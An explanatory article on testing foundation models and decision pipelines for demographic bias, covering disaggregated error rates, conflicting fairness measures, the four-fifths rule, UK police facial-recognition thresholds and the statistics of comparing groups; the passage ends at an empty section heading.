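# Testing foundation models for bias across demographic groups, and why the whole decision pipeline must be tested too

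## What is a fairness test of a foundation model?

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind, and others analyze medical images. A fairness test of such a model measures how well it works for different groups of people and how the decisions people make with its help affect those groups. Developers often report performance as a single average, which can be good even when the model works poorly for one group.

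For example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a foundation model that learned to recognise disease from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. On a test set of 666 images, it did about as well as three board-certified radiologists, or better. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. CheXzero's AUC was 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity.

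The researchers then compared how often the model missed illness in each group, and found much larger gaps between groups than the radiologists had shown. On more than 350,000 X-rays from Boston, the model wrongly labeled women, Black patients and younger adults as healthy more often than other patients. The rate was even higher for Black women. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points. Patients wrongly labeled as healthy may wait longer for treatment.

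Some models do well on the same test. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) breaks down a brain-scan model's results by age, sex, race and make of scanner, and reports broadly consistent performance. The main exceptions were differences between scanner makes on two types of scan, which the paper attributes to the dominance of Siemens machines in the training data. That may explain the differences, but they still affect patients scanned on other machines.

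### Groups and breakdowns

Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex, age and disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Disaggregated evaluation reports a model's results separately for each group instead of as one average. An intersectional group, such as Black women, is defined by two or more attributes.

Testing race and sex one at a time can miss an intersectional group. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Separate breakdowns by sex and race would have shown that the company hired women and Black people,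 but not that Black women had no chance of a job.

Finer groups contain fewer people, so chance plays a larger part in their results. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, rebuilt two published medical models, one that predicts bleeding in patients on a common type of antidepressant and one that predicts stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The gaps between combined groups of race and gender were larger than the gaps for race or gender alone, but most were about as large as one would expect if people had been assigned to groups at random.

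### The table of predictions

Suppose a model screens people for an illness and flags some for a follow-up appointment. Each person falls into one of four groups: ill and flagged, ill and not flagged, not ill and flagged, or not ill and not flagged.

| | Model flags the person | Model does not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person is ill | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Person is healthy | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

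Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. Four common measures follow from it:

- Accuracy is the share of all people whom the model gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- The false-negative rate is the share of ill people whom the model misses: FN / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here the appointment: (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

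Here are invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 ill members.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 60 |
| False negatives | 10 | 40 |
| False positives | 90 | 60 |
| True negatives | 810 | 840 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 6.7% |
| Selection rate | 18% | 12% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but an ill person in group B is four times as likely to go undiagnosed. The model misses 30 more ill people in group B but raises 30 fewer false alarms there, and accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. Even a disaggregated evaluation can therefore hide a serious gap if it reports only accuracy.

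The type of error that causes harm depends on the label the model predicts. Yang and colleagues measured missed illness by the false-negative rate when the label was a disease. For the label "no finding", they used the false-positive rate, because a false positive there means the model classified a sick patient as healthy.

The counts also depend on the threshold somebody chooses. Many models, including CheXzero, produce a score, and the output becomes a "yes" only when the score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more ill people but also raises more false alarms. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so it doesn't show which patients a clinic would miss at the threshold it uses.

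### Accuracy and outcomes

A model's accuracy, or how often it is right, can differ between demographic groups without a difference in outcomes, such as who gets an appointment, a job interview or a loan. Outcomes can also differ when accuracy is the same.

If a disease affects 200 in 1,000 people in one group and 100 in 1,000 in another, a model that never errs will flag 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. These rates differ even though the model misses no ill person. A hiring tool could shortlist 10% of men and 10% of women, but choose the men well and the women almost at random. The selection rates would match, but the best-qualified women would still lose their places to weaker candidates. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) notes that hardly anyone regards equal selection rates as enough for fairness. Equal error rates aren't obviously enough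 either, and it is often mathematically impossible to equalise every measure at once.

The choice of measure depends partly on what the tester can find out. A later scan or biopsy can often confirm whether a patient was ill, so tests of medical models can count errors. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so tests of hiring tools tend to use selection rates.

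### One model, many uses

This arithmetic also applies to other models. A bank that builds a model to predict loan defaults knows roughly who will apply, what decision will follow and how a mistake would harm the applicant. It can use records of past applicants to fill in the table.

The maker of a foundation model can do this, at most, for the uses it thinks of. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the Stanford University report that introduced the term, chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and other people build on it, sometimes for purposes its makers did not foresee. Foundation models now include models that write text, models that interpret pictures and other media, and models that generate images or video, all of which Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) cover in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation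 Models*.

Anthis and colleagues explain that a model with no fixed use has no single population to test on and no fixed list of attributes it should ignore. A tool that predicts reoffending serves a particular jurisdiction, so its testers can match that jurisdiction's mix of people. A language model may serve anyone, and the text it learned from isn't a list of people. The attributes to ignore also depend on the use, since a lender may want gender kept out of a credit decision, while a doctor may need to know that a patient is pregnant.

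Harm also depends on how the model is used. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) gives the example of a language model that handles African American English poorly. This may harm Black people if the task involves text in that dialect, but harm nobody if the task is to describe plants. Gaps between groups can change even within one medical specialty. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compared ways of adapting a single model, Rad-DINO, to different diagnostic tasks. Adaptations that improved overall performance could change these gaps but did not consistently shrink them.

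Anthis and colleagues conclude that a generally fair language model is impossible. Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically. Under this argument, nobody can certify a model as fair for every use, but people can still test its fairness for a stated use on a stated population, as the researchers recommend.

There is still a reason to test the base model, the foundation model before anyone adapts it to an application. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every application inherits the defects of the model beneath it, so one flaw could reach people through many products. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, and argue that researchers still know little about how developers' choices affect fairness in the applications built on a model.

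### Model, system and society

Raman and colleagues separate three levels at which a tester can look for unfairness. At the model level, the tester checks whether the outputs are worse for some groups. Speech recognition programs, for instance, make more mistakes with speakers of African American English. At the system level, the tester checks what happens when an organisation acts on those outputs. If a court relies on automatic transcripts, the mistakes can enter the official record and affect a judgment. At the society level, the tester examines the accumulated effect of many such decisions. For example, a group may end up with worse health care overall because diagnostic tools keep missing its illnesses.

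System-level testing follows the decision pipeline from who enters the process, through the model's output, to the decision and its result. British police searches by face are an example, although they use specialised software rather than a general-purpose model. According to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, police start with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. The software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people whom police have detained and returns possible matches. A trained operator inspects these and passes any match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. Police run around 25,000 such searches a month.

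At the setting that police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person's photograph was in the database. The test also found that in some circumstances the software was more likely to wrongly return people from certain groups. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that at a lower setting, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, but 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, which is at least 100 times as high.

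Whether an innocent person is harmed then depends on the operator and the officer. The government says that their checks reduce the risk, and has asked the police inspectorate to look into it. Decisions higher up also affect who is harmed. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A provider, the organisation that supplies a model, could test its software thoroughly and never learn of such a choice, because the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, makes it.

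### Where disaggregated testing came from

Medicine adopted reporting by demographic group before AI did. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began to require that clinical trials report results by age, race and gender. The landmark study in AI, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that darker-skinned women would be properly represented. The programs got between 6.3% and 12.1% of all faces wrong, but their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. An overall error rate can hide the worst group's rate because it averages the groups' rates, weighted by their size. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces, so the 34.7% error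 rate of IBM's program for them added only 7.4 percentage points to its overall rate of 12.1%. Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, then proposed that developers publish a "model card" with every model, a document of one or two pages that states the model's intended uses and its results for single and intersectional groups.

Developers widely adopted model cards, but mostly without reporting results for each demographic group. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 evaluations by outsiders. The developers' reporting on bias was sparse and declining, while the outsiders covered bias more broadly and rigorously. Part of the problem is that the original guidance for model cards predates general-purpose models, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out. The guidance suits a smile detector, which has a right answer for each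 photograph, better than a chatbot.

The result of a fairness test on a chatbot can also depend on how the request is worded. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They checked the text for stereotyped words and set 5% as the rate at which an auditor would report a problem. The rate passed that threshold for all four groups when the model continued a story, but for none when it wrote a personnel memo. The test covered only one small model and four kinds of request, but it shows that two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts. The researchers propose a "Fairness Card" that would require testers to disclose their prompts, their scoring and how they count refusals to answer.

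Even if developers reported their model tests better, we would still know little about the rest of the pipeline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which reports on a 2025 index that scores developers on openness, describes the whole industry as opaque about how people use its models and how that use affects society.

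## Which differences between groups should be measured?

Fairness measures often conflict, so a tester has to choose which ones matter for the decision at hand. Most measures in use are versions of four basic ones. A tester can calculate three of these from a group's table of predictions, but also needs the model's scores for the fourth.

### Four kinds of equality

- Equal selection rates: the model says "yes" to the same share of each group, however many true cases the group contains.
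- Equal error rates: the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate are both the same in every group.
- Equal precision: TP / (TP + FP) is the same in every group. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right.
- Equal calibration: P(case | score = s) is the same in every group, for every score s. Among people with a score of 30%, the same share of each group turn out to be cases.

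Researchers call these demographic parity, equalised odds, predictive parity and sufficiency, the names that Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Calibration is stricter than sufficiency because the share of cases must also match the score. For example, if 40% of the people with a score of 30% are ill in both groups, the score is equally wrong for both, so it can meet sufficiency but is not calibrated.

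A model can be calibrated for two groups and still have different precision in each. Suppose such a model flags everyone with a score above 50%. If the people it flags mostly have scores near 90% in one group and near 60% in the other, its precision will be about 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

### Why they cannot all be equal

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people. An illness affects 200 people in group A and 100 in group B. A model flags 80% of the ill people in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are ill.

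| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives | 40 | 20 |
| False positives | 40 | 20 |
| True negatives | 760 | 880 |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 96% |
| Selection rate | 20% | 10% |

The model's results are identical across the groups on two of these measures but differ on the other three. A healthy person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm.

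This follows from the counts alone. Call the share of a group who are ill p, the share of ill people the model finds t, and its precision v. In a group of N people, the model finds tpN ill people. Those are a share v of its flags, so it raises tpN / v flags in all, of which tpN(1 − v) / v are wrong. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N healthy people gives:

False-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

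For group A, the false-positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. For group B, the first term is only 0.111, so the rate is 2.2%. If t and v are the same in both groups, the group with more illness must have the higher false-positive rate. The selection rate, pt / v, and the overall share of mistakes also rise with p. Alexandra Chouldechova published the equation for the false-positive rate in 2017.

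Closing one gap between the groups opens another. Raising group B's false-positive rate to 5% while still finding 80 ill people would mean 45 false alarms there instead of 20, and precision would drop to 64%. Equalising selection rates at 20% would mean flagging 200 people in group B, which has only 100 ill members, so at least half of those flags would be wrong.

The conflict disappears if the groups have the same rate of illness. It also disappears if the model never raises a false alarm, because the false-positive rate is then zero for every group. Such a model can still miss ill people, as long as it misses the same share of each group, but its selection rates will differ between groups. The conflict also disappears if the model never finds an ill person, though that model would help no one.

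Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in 2016. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y the average score of ill people, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its rate of illness, p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be too. The groups' rates of illness can differ only if prediction is perfect, with x equal to 0 and y equal to 1.

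Both results concern exact equality. If 11% of group A were ill instead of 20%, its false-positive rate would be about 2.5%, compared with 2.2% for group B, and few people would care about that difference.

### Error rates or calibration?

The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk far more often than white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about as likely to be correct for either group. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

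The argument for equal error rates is that someone who will not reoffend should not be more likely to get a high-risk rating because other members of the same group reoffend more often. Ratings that are right equally often for each group on average can still put that person at this disadvantage.

The best objection to comparing groups by error rate is that error rates depend on the mix of risks in each group as well as on the model. Suppose a calibrated model can sort people only into those with a 60% risk of illness and those with a 10% risk. Group A has 400 people at the higher risk and 600 at the lower, so 300 are ill. Group B has 100 at the higher risk and 900 at the lower, so 150 are ill. A clinic that invites only the people at higher risk misses 20% of the ill people in group A (60 of 300) and 60% of those in group B (90 of 150).

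That gap is large, yet the clinic has treated everyone with the same risk alike. To cut group B's rate to 20%, it would have to invite 600 more people at 10% risk from group B, while turning away all 600 people in group A with the same risk.

Calibration is useful because a given score then means the same thing for everyone, so a doctor can apply one threshold to all patients. Better prediction also tends to improve calibration. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model, if it can take group membership into account, is calibrated for each group, but its error rates generally differ between groups. A tester who insisted on equal error rates could therefore reject the most accurate model available.

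But calibration is too easy to achieve. In the first example, a model that gave everyone in group A a score of 20% and everyone in group B a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, even though it didn't distinguish between people in the same group. With a threshold of 15%, it would flag all of group A and none of group B. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. A developer may have detailed data on one group and crude data on another, and still produce a score that is calibrated for both. Group B's 60% miss rate might mean that its illness is hard to predict, or that nobody collected the information that would predict it. Neither calibration nor the miss rate can be used to tell which explanation is right, and whether the gap is unfair depends on its cause. But the miss rate at least shows that ill people in group B are being harmed.

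### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and three other US agencies adopted a rule for employers based on selection rates. It appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In the version in force in 2024 (EEOC, 2024), the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disadvantage that the employer may have to justify even if nobody intended it.

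The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives impact ratios of 85%, 80% and 75%, so only the American Indian ratio is below four-fifths. The document describes the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb for drawing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition.

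Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the threshold can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged applicants from the group. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. For instance, an employer that advertises widely to women may attract more unqualified women, and so select a smaller share of the women who apply while hiring more women than before.

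The rule applies to race, sex and ethnic group, and the guidelines do not cover age or disability. They also do not require employers to compare combinations such as Black women. The 1979 document states that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to adversely affect a subgroup, although it adds that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. Emma DeGraffenreid's case against General Motors had already shown how that assumption can fail.

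An impact ratio takes no account of how many people applied. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a study of 4 million job applications, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) therefore count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and a significance test also gives a result of at least 1.96. The test is a pooled two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and q is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the procedure favoured neither group, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

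Suppose the flags in the first worked example were job interviews. The impact ratio would be 0.5 and z would be 6.3, far higher than chance would normally produce. If each group had only 40 applicants and the employer interviewed eight from one and four from the other, the ratio would still be 0.5 but z would be 1.25. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 48%, z would be 2.8 and the ratio 0.96, which indicates a real but small difference. Requiring both conditions is stricter than the 1979 guidance, under which the agencies normally use the ratio alone unless the number of selections is large.

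Equal selection rates are the most politically contested of the four aims. The model in that example finds true cases equally well in both groups and is right equally often, but it still fails the four-fifths rule because one group has more cases. An employer could close the gap by choosing worse candidates or by holding groups to different standards. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its central objection is that they contemplate liability for unequal effects "without regard to an employer's likely intent" and so push employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department had to choose between risking a lawsuit and discarding a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better.

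The usual reply is that a gap is only the start of the inquiry. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school education or a passing test score for jobs, although neither was significantly related to those jobs. Under the statute as Congress amended it in 1991, once a complainant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

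The guidelines were still in effect when the Justice Department issued its opinion in June 2026. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding its interpretation of them, effective January 2027. The statute would remain in place after that, and testers could still calculate impact ratios.

### Choosing a measure from the harm

When a model misses an illness, it harms people who are ill, so the natural measure to compare between groups is the false-negative rate, the share of ill people the model misses. Comparing selection rates would mislead here, because a group with more illness needs more appointments.

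Because false accusations harm innocent people, testers should measure the false-positive rate for each group. They should also measure precision, the share of matches that are correct, so that investigators know how far to trust a match. Precision can be poor even when the false-positive rate looks low. If one person in 1,000 is a suspect and the system identifies every suspect, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about ten false matches for each correct one.

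The ideal measure for hiring would be the share of good candidates that the employer rejects. Employers rarely have the records to calculate this, so the selection rate is a substitute. It needs to come with evidence that the tool picks people who do the job well.

Calibration matters most when someone uses the score itself, such as a doctor who tells a patient that their risk of a stroke is 30%. The interpretation of every measure also depends on whether being flagged helps or harms a person. A high selection rate benefits a group if a flag leads to a medical appointment, but burdens it if a flag leads to a fraud investigation.

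### The effect of the threshold

Two groups can have the same area under the curve (AUC) even when the model misses far more ill people in one of them. Unlike selection rates, error rates and precision, AUC doesn't change with the threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores within each group. Suppose the ill people in group A score 0.8 and 0.6 and the healthy people 0.4 and 0.2, while the scores in group B are half as high. In each group every ill person outranks every healthy one, so the AUC is a perfect 1 for both. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model finds all the ill people in group A and none in group B.

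Something similar happens with the British police's face-search software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, which is not a foundation model but also uses a threshold to turn scores into matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software using photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people with a photograph in the database and 3,914 for people without one.

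With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The three exceptions were searches for a white woman, a Black woman and a Black man, so the results were almost identical for every group. But a search without a threshold also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database, and all of those candidates are wrong.

The table gives the error rates at three thresholds. A false positive is a search for an absent person that returns at least one candidate above the threshold. A false negative is a search for a present person that fails to return the right photograph among its top two candidates.

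| Group searched for | False positives at 0.9 | at 0.8 | at 0.7 | False negatives at 0.9 | at 0.8 | at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 0.04% | 11.6% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Asian | 0% | 4.0% | 43.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 5.5% | 51.0% | 13.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

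At a threshold of 0.9, there are no false matches, but the software misses Black people about six times as often as Asian people. At 0.8, misses are rare in every group, but the groups differ in their rates of false matches. Among the Black volunteers, almost all the false matches involve women, which a breakdown by race alone would not have shown.

Whether a disparity grows or shrinks can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the ratio of the Black to the white false-positive rate from more than 100 to about 4, but raises the difference from 5.5 to 39 percentage points. The difference is the better guide to how many extra people the software wrongly returns. The ratio at 0.8 is also unreliable, because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error (a measure of chance variation) just as large.

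A false positive puts people in the database at risk, because the police may treat them as possible suspects. They usually belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph, so it also matters how often the police search for each group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that if the police searched equally often for all six groups at a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searches can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. But its arrest figures show that the bias remains. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men account for 69% of the arrests and would make up 29% of the wrong candidates.

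Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order a month later. Wilding and Boffey report that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory test, even a threshold of 0.9 lost only 8% of correct matches. Image quality may explain part of the difference, since the volunteers' photographs were generally good and security camera images often are not. Some of the matches lost in police searches must also have been wrong, and the police figures do not separate these from useful leads.

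The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is now in use. The government's *Summary* gives a success rate of over 99% at the operational setting. The test reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the false-positive gaps appear. Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, heard of it more than a year later. Its deputy commissioner calls the delay disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. Police forces would still have to choose those settings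 and keep to them.

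## How is accuracy compared across groups on real records?

To compare a model's error rates between groups, a tester usually runs it on past records whose correct answers are known and counts the mistakes for each group. Most of the difficulty is in the choices the tester makes beforehand, because each can create a gap between groups, hide one or change its size.

### Before the model runs

The tester first settles what the model is for, because that determines which mistakes do harm. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) discusses three kinds of hospital model. For one that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can arrange extra care at home, it proposes comparing the share of true cases missed in each group. For a sepsis alarm, it proposes comparing missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them.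 For a model that predicts death in hospital, false positives are serious too, since they may lead doctors to discuss the aims of care with a family too early.

Next the tester needs the right answers, or labels. Radiologists can assign them by looking at the X-rays, or software can extract them from the reports radiologists wrote at the time. Expert labels are more trustworthy but take too long to produce for large collections. CheXpert, a widely used collection of about 223,000 X-rays from Stanford, mostly has software labels, but five radiologists labeled its test set of 500 examinations by majority vote, according to *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021). Labels from reports and images can differ, and *VisualCheXbert* (2021) presents software meant to reduce the discrepancy.

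The choice of labels can change the size of a gap. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues used a language model instead of older rule-based software to extract labels from the reports. The gap between Black and white patients shrank by 18% to 24% in the three models they give figures for. They also trained the models on the new labels, so the drop may come from better models, better measurement or both.

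Some mistakes don't show up in the labels. If a doctor sends a sick patient home and the patient never returns, the patient may be recorded as healthy. A group with less access to follow-up care can therefore appear to have fewer missed cases than it has.

### Who belongs to which group?

Records may contain people's own answers about their race or sex, or the tester may have to guess from a name, an address or a photograph. Self-reports are usually better for medical tests because they don't depend on a person's appearance or on the model under test. But the categories can be coarse. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, point out that CheXpert's race labels have no separate Hispanic category, so testers can't use them to measure errors for Hispanic patients. Staff also sometimes fill in the answer themselves instead of asking the patient.

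Guessing people's groups mixes the groups together, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a model misses 10% of 900 ill people in group A and 30% of 100 ill people in group B, and the tester guesses correctly for 90% of each group. The people labeled B will be 90 members of B and 90 members of A, and the model will have missed 20% of them. It will have missed about 10% of the people labeled A, so a gap of 20 percentage points will look like about 10. If the guess is wrong more often for the same people the model gets wrong, the measured gap could be too large or too small. Inferred identity is the right thing to measure when the concern is that someone will react to it, as when a recruiter reads a name.

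Records that don't give a patient's race cause a different problem. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists the race of 28.2% of CheXpert patients as unknown, and only 4.8% as Black. Researchers commonly drop patients whose race is unknown, as Askari and Golnari did. That is harmless only if the model does equally well for the patients kept and the patients dropped. Suppose it misses 20 of 100 ill Black patients whose race is recorded, and 20 of another 40 whose race is not. The tester will report a miss rate of 20% for Black patients, but the true rate is 29%.

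Merging categories hides people in a similar way. In one of its datasets, *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* lists no race for 165 of 941 patients, and it groups any race with fewer than 20 patients under "Others". It is better to keep people with no recorded race as a separate group and calculate how much the result would change if they all belonged to one group or another.

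### Setting the threshold

The tester should choose the threshold on one set of patients and count the errors on another. A threshold tuned on the test patients fits their peculiarities, so the error rates come out too low. Yang and colleagues, who studied the chest X-ray model CheXzero, and Askari and Golnari both chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J. J is the share of ill people the model finds, plus the share of healthy people it clears, minus 1. J gives both shares equal weight, but a clinic screening for a serious illness might accept many more false alarms to catch a few more cases. The gap between groups at the clinic's threshold could be quite different from the published one.

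In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for comparing groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) show how much using the same threshold for every group can matter. They trained a conventional X-ray classifier and found a significant racial gap in how often it labeled sick patients as healthy, but no significant gap in AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

### How precise are the error rates?

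A measured error rate is an estimate, and other patients would have given a slightly different one. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Its simplest form is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of people who could have suffered that error. For the false-negative rate, n is the number of ill people in the group. If a model misses 10% of 100 ill people, the margin is about 6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 16%. With 1,000 ill people, the margin is about 2 points.

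This formula is unreliable when there are few cases. If a model misses none of 20 ill people, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never miss anyone in the group. Sutariya and Petersen instead use the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0% to 16%. In the simulations in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), simple intervals became roughly reliable at about 100 people per group.

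A large set of images can still contain few cases, which makes estimates of accuracy less certain. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a conventional model that looks for enlarged hearts on 22,281 X-rays. It detected 43% of cases in white patients (±2 points) and 60% in Black patients (±6 points), but it also raised more false alarms for Black patients. The margin of error for Black patients was wide even though 1,164 of the images were theirs.

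Before collecting data, a tester can work out how many cases a comparison needs. With two groups of equal size, the number of true cases in each is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. To tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 15%, the tester needs about 690 true cases per group. If one person in ten is a case, that means about 6,900 people per group. If the smaller group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, the tester would need about 138,000 patients' records to find enough of its members. Larger gaps take far fewer cases to detect, and telling 10% from 30% takes only about 62 per group.

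The tester should report the confidence interval for the difference between two groups' error rates. Checking whether the groups' separate intervals overlap is a common mistake. Suppose a model misses 10% of 500 ill people in one group and 15% of 500 in the other. The separate intervals run from 7.4% to 12.6% and from 11.9% to 18.1%, so they overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 9.1 percentage points, which excludes zero.

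A gap between groups can be large and still fail a significance test. Sutariya and Petersen's comparison of AUC relied on only about 35 healthy X-rays from each racial group, too few to rule out a meaningful difference. To show that two groups fare about equally, the tester should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit in either direction. Askari and Golnari used this kind of equivalence test for a related question about privacy.

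These formulas assume independent cases, but medical datasets often contain several images of the same person. If a model misses a patient's illness on one X-ray, it will probably miss it on the next. Testers can allow for this with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples. They draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have as many as it contains, then recalculate the gap. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, drew 20,000 such samples and kept all the images of each patient they drew. Drawing individual images instead would make the intervals too narrow.

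Retraining the same model from a different random start can change the gap between groups, and bootstrapping the test patients does not capture this variation. Askari and Golnari therefore repeated their main experiments three times, though three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

### Small groups and many comparisons

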